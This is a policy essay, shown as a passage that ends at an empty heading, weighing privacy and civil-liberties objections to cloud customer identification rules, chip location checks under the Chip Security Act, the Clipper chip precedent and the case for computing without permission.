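A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The preamble to the proposal would therefore have required providers to collect basic information from every prospective customer, although they would have had to verify only the foreign ones. The draft text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces in a public database of AI laws, would also have required providers to exercise "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claimed to be a US person. The rule would have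 stopped applying to an account once the provider had established that the customer and all the owners were US persons, so Americans would have had to identify themselves to be exempt.

It is not entirely clear which documents a customer would have had to show. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group in Washington, argued in its comment that only a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate would be enough, and that a driving licence would not, because foreign visitors can get one.

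CDT probably overstated this. The draft defined a US person to include "any person located in the United States", so a licence with an Ohio address would have been decent evidence of that. But providers can't easily tell where online customers are, since anyone can route traffic through a US server, and Americans living abroad would have had to rely on their citizenship. A cautious provider might well have asked for the passport anyway. CDT also expected many providers to keep copies to show auditors, though the draft required lasting records only for foreign customers.

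### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of that year, but none appeared. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Order 14110, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and for a related duty to make foreign resellers check their customers. His own Order 13984, which includes the instruction to verify foreign customers, remained in force. In March 2025 AGORA still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted. Three months later Trump amended the 2015 order that had declared the emergency but left it in force (Jenner & Block, *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*).

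No final version or formal withdrawal seems to have followed. The identity checks therefore look dormant, but a future Commerce Department could revive them without a new law. The remote access rule that BIS adopted in November 2026 relies on export control authority instead and targets companies that use very large clusters.

### What the commenters objected to

The most serious legal complaint was about the reports on AI training. CDT pointed out that providers would give the government customers' names, payment details and login records without the subpoena or court order that the Stored Communications Act normally requires. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) made the same point for a coalition that includes technology companies and human-rights groups. Neither organisation opposed the aim of stopping hackers.

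CDT also thought the trigger for a report was far too broad. The draft's list of malicious activities a model might assist included disinformation and "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up passwords and the like). Almost any model that generates text or images could help with that. BIS planned to narrow the definition by publishing technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold, but people had to comment on the draft before seeing them.

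The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of hosting firms, data centres and domain registries, doubted that a provider could tell whether a customer was training a model. This is only partly right, because chip-hours and network traffic reveal a fair amount about what a large customer is doing. But a provider that wrongly concluded that a customer was training a model would send that customer's details to the Commerce Department.

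The coalition mainly objected that the definition of infrastructure was too broad. If "software that is not predefined" means anything a user can upload, the definition covers blogging platforms and folders of family photos. Another commenter, the Motion Picture Association, whose members have an interest in finding the people behind pirate sites, wanted a similarly broad reading and had argued that the definition covered web hosting and domain registration. BIS expressly excluded domain registration, and an ordinary reading also excludes most blogging platforms, because their users can't install an operating system. The coalition had better evidence in BIS's own commentary, which included proxy services and content delivery networks even though they hardly fit the definition. That gave providers good reason to fear that BIS would read everything else loosely too. Such a reading might even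 have covered virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to keep their browsing private.

The number of companies the rule would affect was unclear. BIS's low estimate was 25, while the coalition pointed to a census category for hosting and data processing with more than 17,000 entities. Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized.

The coalition also disputed BIS's estimate that one identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, citing a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 per review. The coalition represents companies that would have paid for the checks, so it has an incentive to quote high figures, and a bank's review of a client is probably a poor guide to the cost of signing up someone who wants a $10-a-month server. But even a $39 check would cost more than three months of that customer's rent. A large provider could absorb this, while a small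 host might stop serving foreigners.

In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center listed what people use rented servers for, including private document storage, Bitcoin nodes, AI models and VPNs, and predicted that most Americans would leave domestic providers to avoid the checks. That prediction seems far-fetched, given how readily people hand over their details elsewhere. The group also warned of a threat to free speech, but it argued mostly about privacy and did not explain how the two are connected. They are connected because someone who runs her own server does not need a social media company's permission to publish, so her hosting company may be the only business that can either name her or take her offline.

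Under the draft, a provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse, but the exemption was tied to "voluntary cooperation" with law enforcement. The group feared that companies would volunteer customers' data to qualify. The coalition pointed out that a provider with an approved programme would still have to check for suspicious identity evidence, which presupposes collecting some identity evidence.

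### The argument against general identification

The comments can be assembled into one argument with four premises:

1. A general duty to identify customers ends anonymous hosting.
2. Governments will demand the stored identity data, or criminals will steal it.
3. Journalists, dissidents and foreigners bear most of the cost.
4. Serious offenders get past the check with false or borrowed identities.

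**Therefore:** the duty takes privacy from a great many lawful users and buys little security.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4. If identity checks did stop serious offenders, someone could accept every other premise and still think the checks were justified.

### How anonymous hosting is now

Most hosting is already not anonymous. Respondents to BIS's first request for comments, in 2021, said that providers don't all collect the same data but normally ask for an email address and a means of payment. A customer who pays with her own card has already identified herself to her bank, and usually to her host.

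The premise holds for the minority of customers who pay in cryptocurrency or with a prepaid card and give only an email address. Under the draft, foreigners could no longer have done this at any covered American provider, and Americans could have done it only at providers willing to take their word for their nationality. Both groups could have used providers abroad instead, but CDT warned that foreign customers might then get less secure services.

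Identifying cloud customers would not have stopped anyone from publishing under a pseudonym, since readers still would not have known who the writer was. But people who could get into the host's files would have been able to identify her. How much that matters depends on who those people are and how easily they could get in.

### What happens to stored identity data

The scheme was meant to help officials obtain customer data. The draft's statement of purpose says that providers should keep these records "to facilitate law enforcement requests", and BIS chose the two-year period with such requests in mind. Except for the reports on AI training, investigators would still have needed the usual legal process, such as a subpoena, to see a customer's file. Supporters can fairly say that this is far from mass surveillance, but the files would still identify people nobody suspects, stay searchable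 for years and, because they include login records, grow each time the customer accessed her server.

The other danger is that customers' identity records could be stolen. The Consumer Choice Center cited no actual breach, but many have occurred. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had broken into a system that an outside contractor used for customer support, and may have seen photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. Discord is a large company, and it had asked for identity documents only in limited cases. A small host legally required to check every foreign customer would probably use a contractor too.

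The usual reply is that providers already hold billing data, so a thief who breaks in today gets nearly as much. This reply is strong for customers of the largest providers, some of whom have already shown identity documents, but weaker for everyone else. A customer can cancel a stolen card in minutes, but she can't change her date of birth or her face, and a scan of her passport helps a criminal open accounts in her name.

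A retention rule also makes the file bigger than the customer list. Suppose a host has 90,000 foreign customers who stay for three years on average, so that 30,000 leave each year and 30,000 replace them. If it must keep records for two years after they go, it holds

90,000 + (2 × 30,000) = 150,000 files

and 60,000 of them belong to people who no longer use the service.

Better drafting could remove much of this risk. The proposal let providers keep "a copy or description" of a document, so a host could have noted that it had seen a valid passport and deleted the scan. CDT wanted the final rule to require providers to delete Americans' data promptly and to keep less data about everyone else, for less time. BIS asked whether to require deletion for American customers and whether privacy-protecting technology could verify identities. The risk of theft is therefore a strong objection to the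 rule as drafted and to the habits of nervous compliance departments, but a much weaker objection to identity checks in general.

### Who bears the cost

The privacy burden would have fallen mostly on foreigners, by design. CDT called the two-year retention requirement disproportionate because it applied to every non-American customer, regardless of risk. For most of them it would have been a nuisance, but it could do much more harm to a dissident, who may fear her own government far more than the American one.

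GNI warned of harm to civil society groups and marginalised people around the world. Neither CDT nor the Consumer Choice Center gave an example of a hosting company's records exposing a journalist or dissident, but an email provider's records did so in a well-known case. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website a summary of a censorship order. Yahoo, which later helped to found GNI, gave the Chinese authorities records that linked the message to his newspaper's office, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

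Shi's case supports the objection because an IP address and a time identified him, and the 2024 draft would have required hosts to log the same details for foreign customers. But Yahoo had these records without any customer identification law, and it was doing business in China, where the police could demand them directly. Unless it steals them, a foreign government usually has a harder time getting records from a company in Virginia.

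People in allied countries also objected. Allison and Triolo mention a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that American cloud checks and reporting would threaten privacy and trade secrets. Europeans still remembered Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American mass surveillance. Allison and Triolo suggest an alternative in which AI developers report to their own governments, which then share selected information with each other. The American provider would confirm only that its customer had filed a report. This would suit a company in Paris, but it would not help a developer who is trying to avoid her own government.

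### Whether the checks would catch serious offenders

Several people told BIS in 2021 that competent hackers would get around identity checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a weightier source, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the president. In September 2023 the committee concluded that the checks described in Order 13984 were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers and might annoy allies whose help the United States needs. Its members' companies stood to bear some of the costs. The committee was also judging a version that included national identity information. BIS dropped the identity numbers four months later, which made the checks less intrusive and, if anything, easier to get around.

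For small accounts, the premise seems right. A hacker may need a server for only a few days. He can sign up with a stolen identity, pay someone to open the account for him, break into someone else's server or use a host in another country. If he uses a stolen identity, the records will lead investigators to the victim. The checks would still stop some careless offenders and raise costs for the rest. But Internet Infrastructure Coalition members were entitled to ask for evidence of how many offenders the checks would stop, and BIS had little to offer.

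Borrowing an identity is harder for a very large purchase. Someone who wants thousands of chips for months has to move tens of millions of dollars, sign a contract and usually talk to the provider's sales staff. A shell company can hide the real buyer, as banks have found with their own customer checks, but it leaves incorporation papers and payments that an investigator can follow. The fourth premise is therefore weaker for larger purchases.

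### One server and 10,000 chips

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks only for very large purchases. They suggested a starting threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and put its training cost at an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time. Providers would track each customer's total compute using the chip-hours they billed.

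Consider a Turkish journalist in exile in Berlin who rents one small server for her blog at $10 a month, and a firm that rents 10,000 H100s. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the journalist's server performs 100 billion operations a second, it gets through about 3 × 10¹⁸ in a year, and she would reach the threshold after more than six million years. The firm's chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, do more than that every second:

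10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁸ = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

At $2 per chip-hour the firm would have spent about $28 million by then.

Under the 2024 proposal, the journalist would have had to give her legal name, Berlin address and phone number, and the host would have logged each of her visits. If she kept the blog for three years, the host would have kept her file for at least five years. An American firm with 10,000 chips would have had no further duties once it had shown that it and its owners were American. A foreign firm of that size would have had to answer the same questions as the journalist, and its training run might also have had to be reported. Egan and Heim's scheme would exempt the journalist and check a firm of that size whatever its nationality.

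However, the firm's managers would have to disclose more than she would have. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the home address, date and place of birth, nationality and government identity number of key personnel and owners, as well as a general description of what the compute is for. They also list as a possible sign of high risk having directors or senior managers affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern", which could put some Chinese scientists under suspicion for ordinary academic ties. Still, this might affect a few dozen people at each of a few companies, most of whom have already given the same details to a bank.

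A high threshold answers most of the privacy argument, but partly by giving up the 2024 proposal's original aim of tracing hackers. Egan and Heim's check would not cover a hacker who wants one server for a week. They concede that it would also miss smaller AI models that already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, but they say a threshold low enough to capture every model would collect too much information to be useful. A government can find large AI developers without identifying bloggers, but it can't trace hackers through their hosting accounts that way, because hackers and bloggers rent the same cheap servers.

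A threshold also gives customers a reason to split their purchases. Egan and Heim expected this and wanted providers to share information, while preserving privacy, about customers who buy from several of them at once. Avellar and Grunewald also think a platform for sharing information would probably be necessary, and propose that providers report each customer's total compute to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. To discover that several accounts belong to one buyer, someone has to compare accounts that are each below the threshold. If those reports covered every customer, the journalist would be in a government file even though she uses very little compute.

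Requiring reports only above a minimum level of use would prevent that. If the minimum were a tenth of the threshold, it would exclude everyone who spends less than about $2.8 million in the example above, and an evader would have to split a GPT-4-sized project among at least ten providers to avoid being reported. Some proposals set no such minimum for their records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out a way to pause AI development worldwide, would have cloud providers log "all access and usage patterns" under each user's identity. Providers would also refuse to sell large amounts of compute to unverified customers, but the threshold for those sales does not clearly limit whose records they keep.

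## Objections to location checks built into chips

A location check concerns a piece of hardware, usually in a data centre that a company owns, and does not require any customer's name, so most objections to customer files do not apply to it. Opponents of the Chip Security Act make three other claims, often without distinguishing between them. They say that location checks are a way of spying on users, make chips easier to attack, and are a step towards a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely.

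Each claim depends on different facts. A check spies on users if it reveals something about people or their work to someone who could use it against them. It weakens security if it gives an attacker something new, such as a way into the machine or a list of where sensitive chips are. The kill-switch claim has two versions, and disproving the first doesn't disprove the second. The technical version is that the check itself can stop the chip. The political version is that the check can't, but governments that know where every chip is will soon want to switch off the ones in the wrong place.

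### China's summons and Nvidia's denial

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip already on sale. According to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The quoted passage names no expert and describes no test. American politicians were discussing such functions at the time. Senator Cotton's bill was two months old, and another lawmaker had proposed combining location checks with restrictions on whether a chip could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. But proposals to add these functions are poor evidence that the H20 already had them.

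The Chinese government also had reasons to discourage its companies from buying American chips, since it wants them to buy Chinese ones. Its state broadcaster, CGTN, wrongly told viewers in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* that the Chip Security Act provides for a remote kill switch.

Nvidia replied in August 2025 with a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., whom MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes as a former US government cybersecurity official. In the statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber denied that Nvidia's chips had any of these features and argued that they never should. He wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia published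 the statement in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted, and it stood to gain from persuading both audiences because it wanted Chinese companies to keep buying the H20 and Congress not to interfere with its products.

The argument against kill switches is sound whoever makes it, but it barely applies to location checks. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, and cited "find my phone" as an example that is not a backdoor. A timing check that a data centre chooses to install would pass his test. Transformer also argued at the time that neither signal timing nor the bill requires a backdoor or a kill switch.

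### The Clipper chip

Reber compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that nearly everyone who objects to chip tracking cites. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. American officials feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed the Clipper chip as an alternative. The cryptographer Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government presented it in April 1993. The chip would encrypt calls strongly, but the government would keep a spare key.

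Use of the Clipper chip was voluntary, but export law gave the government leverage. The law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Products containing Clipper would not face that restriction. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its device, the government agreed to buy a significant number at more than $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the original model.

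The arrangement was called key escrow, meaning that a third party holds a copy of a key. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key, the unit key. The government split its copy of the unit key into two shares and gave them to two different agencies, so that neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary session key. Before any conversation, the chip sent a packet known as the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It held the serial number, the session key (encrypted with the unit key) and a checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the packet was valid:

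32 bits + 80 bits + 16 bits = 128 bits

The chip then encrypted the whole packet with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. An agent tapping the line would use the family key to open the LEAF and read the serial number, then ask the agencies for their two shares of the unit key and combine them. The agent could then use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

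To stop users from leaving out the LEAF, the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a valid one. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that this safeguard was weak, and published the flaw as Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. The receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the LEAF really contained the session key. It could only test the checksum, which had

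2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values

A user could therefore try random LEAFs on his own chip until one passed. The other device would accept it, but an agent who decrypted it would find nothing useful.

NIST, the government's standards agency, played this down. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, quoted Blaze's own estimate that the search took 28 minutes, far too long to wait before a phone call. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely buy a different device or encrypt the call a second time. AT&T pointed out that Blaze had tested a related card called Tessera, and a spokesman said that users of the telephone device could not get at the LEAF, according to an article archived by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group). These replies were fair for phone calls but much weaker for email and stored files, where a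 28-minute delay matters less. By listing easier ways to avoid a wiretap, NIST also came close to admitting that a careful criminal would never have used Clipper.

Only AT&T ever built a full product around Clipper. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a longer checksum, because its database of keys was such an attractive target and because it needed special hardware when software could encrypt almost for free. By the end of the decade, the government had given up and relaxed the export rules. There was little sign afterwards of the harm it had feared. Investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from the evidence.

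### What the precedent supports

The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users shut the government out, but some opponents of chip tracking say it did the opposite. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Blaze had written in his draft that none of his methods would let an attacker read encrypted messages. Critics did worry that someone would break into the key database, but so few people used Clipper that nobody learned whether they were right.

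Blaze did show how hard it is to make a device enforce a rule against its owner. For location checks, this is mainly a reason to doubt that they will work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the checks, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than ones built into tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they are still a powerful deterrent to anyone who would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once. This weakness matters for liberty too, because if smugglers learn to beat the software, officials will want hardware that the owner can't change, and that would be much closer to what Reber objected to.

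The two schemes differ most in what a government or a thief could learn. The Clipper keys would let them listen to private conversations, while a log of location checks would show them where some data-centre chips were. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a group that campaigns for it, rightly stresses this. It adds that a timing check needs only a software update, and that companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper was a classified programme with a secret cipher. The software point is weaker than it looks because, although an owner can inspect and remove software, the next update can also make it do something else. The paper doesn't mention that Clipper was voluntary and the bill's checks would be compulsory, a difference that favours the objectors.

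The Clipper analogy works better for how companies were persuaded. No law forbade AT&T's original device in 1993, yet it disappeared from the market after officials offered the company a better deal. No law required foreign neoclouds to accept tracking in 2026 either, but their supplier, which depends on export licences, did. People who disliked how Clipper reached the market therefore have some reason to dislike this too. But the need for a check is better established this time. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it.

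### Whether a check makes chips easier to attack

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the security argument in the most detail. Manufacturers sell the same chips to American agencies, hospitals and allied armies, so a flaw in the location check could reveal where these customers keep their most sensitive systems. An attacker might also exploit the check to disable the chips. Older chips could keep a flaw for years after the rules changed. The Center also predicts that American chipmakers would lose sales, the industry's usual complaint, but its security argument doesn't depend on that prediction.

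The theft of location data is a real but limited risk, since the locations of commercial data centres are seldom secret. The risk is greater for military data centres, whose locations often are, and Hoefer (2025) warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could broadcast the locations of sensitive sites. But the bill would also accept on-site audits, inventories and sworn statements from American companies that control the chips, so a secret facility could stay off the network.

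Whether an attacker could get in through a location check depends on how the check works. Nvidia said that customers would install the software that became Fleet Intelligence themselves, that anyone could examine its code, and that it could read a GPU's condition but not change how the GPU runs. If so, an attacker who took over Nvidia's portal would see a great deal but could not send the chips a command. But monitoring software can itself be tampered with. The SolarWinds hack of 2020 started with a tampered update to a program that companies and agencies used to monitor their own networks, and the update did much more than monitor once installed. Any new program on a server carries some of this risk. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that software experts think location checks are possible without compromising security. That seems right, although a particular check could still be insecure.

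The objection is a good reason to insist on outside testing, open code and an offline alternative, but not to reject location checks altogether, because data centres already run a lot of similar software.

Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, would prefer stricter customer vetting, closer monitoring of cloud infrastructure and attention to how buyers use their chips. These alternatives are odd from a civil-liberties point of view because they would reveal far more about users than a timed signal does.

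### From location check to kill switch

A timing check cannot stop a chip, which keeps running whether or not the check receives an answer. The technical version of the kill-switch claim is therefore false. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes further and says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them.

The political version of the objection, that location checks will lead to operating licences, has better evidence behind it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Senate bill would require the Commerce and Defense Departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND had already described an offline licence that would let a chip do a limited amount of processing before its owner had to renew. Representative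 Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says he wants both location checks and operating licences. He intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his plan, summarising an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review.

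Still, the step from one to the other is a large one. A smuggler can simply unplug a chip from the internet, so a command to switch off would never reach it. A shutdown that works against smugglers has to happen by default: the chip stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue. That would make every lawful owner depend on whoever grants the permission. Suppose a million chips must each renew every 90 days, the renewals fall evenly across that period, and the licensing server fails for a week:

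7 ÷ 90 × 1,000,000 ≈ 78,000 chips

About 78,000 chips would stop working, and none of them would be smuggled. Reber described this single point of failure, and it is a strong objection to operating licences. His list of equipment that might fail, from CT scanners to casino machines, is less convincing because many of those machines use smaller chips that the bill would not cover.

A location check makes such a licence easier to build, since both need a chip that can prove its identity to a distant server. But modern AI chips can already do that, and cloud customers want them to, because confidential computing depends on it. The chips still lack code that stops them from running without a licence, and a legislature would have to require it.

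### What Nvidia's change of position proves

In March 2026 SIA, the chipmakers' trade group, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". SIA and other trade groups had asked Congress in July 2025 for a full technical review before any legislation. Their members would pay for the checks and might lose foreign customers because of them.

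By then Nvidia had built something close to what SIA doubted was possible. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December that the company had privately demonstrated optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Foster told MIT Technology Review that when Nvidia's representatives were asked about the bill's measures, they said something like "yeah, of course we can do this". This is one sponsor's memory of private conversations, and Foster says the representatives put nothing in writing. But the requirement that Nvidia announced in November 2026 presupposes that Fleet Intelligence can verify a chip's location.

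The objection that location checks are infeasible looks wrong, at least for software checks. The objection that they are untested was stronger. According to Nvidia's technical description, its tool offers signed proof of a chip's identity for the company's two newest generations, but not for the one that includes the H100 and H20, which smugglers have had years to move. Nobody has published results showing how well the tool works when a chip's owner is trying to cheat.

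Nvidia contradicted one part of its 2025 statement but not another. Its case against kill switches stands, since Fleet Intelligence as Nvidia first described it cannot disable anything. But the statement also held that acceptable software must be optional and under the user's control, and a neocloud that must install the tool has no option. Reber's phone comparison fails for the same reason, because people can keep buying phones without turning on "find my phone". Adoption of the tool also does not show that it is harmless, because a company whose chief executive is about to face Congress might accept a security risk it would otherwise have refused. Nvidia has, however, lost its standing to argue that compulsory location checks are unacceptable in principle.

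### Company records and existing telemetry

Supporters of the bill have two main answers to the claim about spying. One is that companies would do the checking and no agency would receive a live feed. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. The group says elsewhere that companies would contact officials only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

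Location records held by a company are much better than a government database, though officials can often demand them. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify their chips "for BIS audits", which suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requests the information and the customer provides it. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang made a more open-ended promise to share information with the government, without saying which information or when.

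The other answer is that chips already send out telemetry. Operators track the power draw and temperature of every GPU, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that if companies may monitor power patterns that could reveal a training schedule, they may also check that a chip is within about 50 miles of where it should be. The group is right that the location check reveals less, since a circle with a radius of 50 miles (80 km) covers about 20,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Slovenia.

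Fleet Intelligence sends readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts, including how busy the GPUs are, how they are configured and what errors they produce, whereas telemetry that an operator collects for its own use stays on its premises. Operators who disliked this could decline the service while it was optional. Nvidia called the data "customer managed and customizable" in 2025, but its announcement of the 2026 requirement does not specify how much of it a neocloud may still withhold. If a neocloud can withhold very little, the requirement to prove location will also force it to report usage, which no rule requires and which gives Nvidia far more information. Separating the two would be simple, since a location check needs no information about the workload.

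Trade groups have noticed a similar danger in Congress. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council objected that a newer version of the bill raises the possibility of "workload verification methods", meaning checks on what the chips are computing. If Congress required those, the spying claim would be true. Flynn's broader complaint is about sales. He calls allied governments' worries about American technology unfounded, but argues, plausibly, that the bill would add to them and that Chinese firms would advertise their chips as tracking-free.

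### Companies, universities and one workstation

Most chips subject to location checks belong to companies outside the United States. A Malaysian data-centre operator has property and trade secrets to protect, and it can reasonably object to a foreign government's rules about equipment it has paid for. But a company has no personal privacy to lose, and it probably publishes its address already. Its customers' privacy is a more serious concern, although a location check reveals only which country their work runs in.

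A small cloud provider has more to lose than a large one, mainly because of the telemetry. If a neocloud in Jakarta had 500 GPUs and half of them were idle, Nvidia would know this when negotiating the firm's next order. If the firm had only three or four big customers, Nvidia might also be able to tell from the usage readings when one of them had started a training run. A large provider could perhaps bargain for better terms, but a small one would probably have to accept whatever Nvidia offered.

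At a university, a location check would reveal almost nothing, since the campus's location is already public. The burden would be administrative, because staff would have to keep the inventory, respond when a chip drops off the network and explain why a professor moved a server to another building. Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds, so a foreign university running its own cluster would be affected only if the bill passed.

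If a person keeps a chip in a workstation at home, the chip's location reveals where she lives. A timing check could not identify her street, but a register linking the chip's serial number to her name and address could, and a log of when the machine was online would reveal something about her daily life. The bill's alternative to signals is an on-site audit, which is routine for a data centre but would be more intrusive for her than a signal because an inspector would have to enter her home. The privacy objection is therefore strongest for individual owners, whom export officials have the least reason to check.

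It is less clear whether the bill would cover expensive gaming cards. Its export categories depend largely on performance, and Nvidia disclosed in October 2023 that new US restrictions covered the GeForce RTX 4090, which people buy to play games at home. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that Nvidia says its software is for managing company fleets, not for tracking consumers. A legal exemption for cards in private homes would be firmer than a company's statement of its intentions.

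### The missing civil-liberties groups

No independent civil-liberties group seems to have publicly opposed location checks on AI chips. A web search found no such statement from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union or the Center for Democracy and Technology, though it could have missed a line in a joint letter or in testimony. The objections on record come from Nvidia, trade associations, a lobbyist, a cybersecurity policy group and the Chinese government.

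Their silence doesn't mean they endorse the checks. These groups have small staffs, and a bill about smuggled servers may not seem relevant to their work. But CDT wrote a detailed comment on the 2024 plan to identify cloud customers, which is almost as obscure a subject. Most likely, the groups have stayed silent because a rule about which country a rack of GPUs is in mostly doesn't threaten the people they defend, as a rule about names and passports does. They would probably take notice of an operating licence of the kind Foster has in mind.

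## The claim that people should be free to compute without permission

Some critics would oppose licensing and monitoring computers even if no record ever leaked. They hold that anyone who owns or rents a computer should be free to run any lawful program on it without asking first, just as people can write what they like in a notebook. They worry that requiring approval for a computation gives officials the power to refuse it.

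### A machine that runs any program

The best-known version of this view is *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk that Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, gave at a hackers' conference in Berlin in 2011. Doctorow imagined two requests to a legislature. One is for wheels that bank robbers can't use to escape. No legislature would agree, because nobody knows how to make such a wheel and everyone else needs the ordinary kind. The other is for a ban on hands-free phones in cars, which is at least possible because a car without the phone is still a car. Doctorow thinks a computer is more like the wheel, but legislators treat it like the car, as if each program were a feature they could remove.

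A general-purpose computer can run any program written for it. According to Doctorow, nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those the law forbids. He says the closest alternative is an ordinary computer with added software that enforces someone else's rules against the owner's wishes, and he calls that software spyware. He cites Sony, which sold six million music CDs that secretly installed a program on buyers' computers. The program blocked attempts to read the song files and hid itself from the owner.

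Doctorow expected people with more serious complaints than the music industry's to make the same demand later. He admitted that some future programs would frighten him too, but he thought bans would not stop them and would lead to surveillance.

A mathematical result supports Doctorow's argument. In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that, trivial cases aside, no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. But officials can enforce a rule about quantity without identifying the program, since they can count 10,000 chips without knowing what they run. In 2011 Doctorow had little reason to think about programs that need that many.

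### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power. He reasoned that if AI becomes as powerful as its critics fear, letting only a few organisations have it would be very dangerous, because everyone else would lose the means to defend themselves.

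Howard would regulate what people do with models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving others its code and its weights (the numbers it learned in training), from deploying it, which means running it as part of a product or service. On this view, strict rules should apply to a hospital that uses a model to read scans, but not to the student who published the model. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted, Howard compares a model's developer to the maker of a web browser, who can't guarantee that nobody will misuse the browser. If the law demanded such a guarantee, he says, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools.

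Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more from prosperity. His *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (2026) credits America's "freedom to innovate" for the fact that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American and only two are European. This is weak evidence about the effect of requiring permission to compute, because Europe also had less venture capital and a market divided by language, and neither America nor Europe required a licence to run a program while these companies were growing.

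Together, these writers' points make an argument in four steps:

1. Nobody can stop a general-purpose computer from running one kind of program without overseeing every kind.
2. To oversee programs, someone must either require permission in advance or inspect what people run.
3. Whoever grants permission gains power over research, speech and competition.
4. That power is more dangerous than the harm it prevents.

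If all four hold, people should not need permission to compute.

### From a gaming card to a data centre

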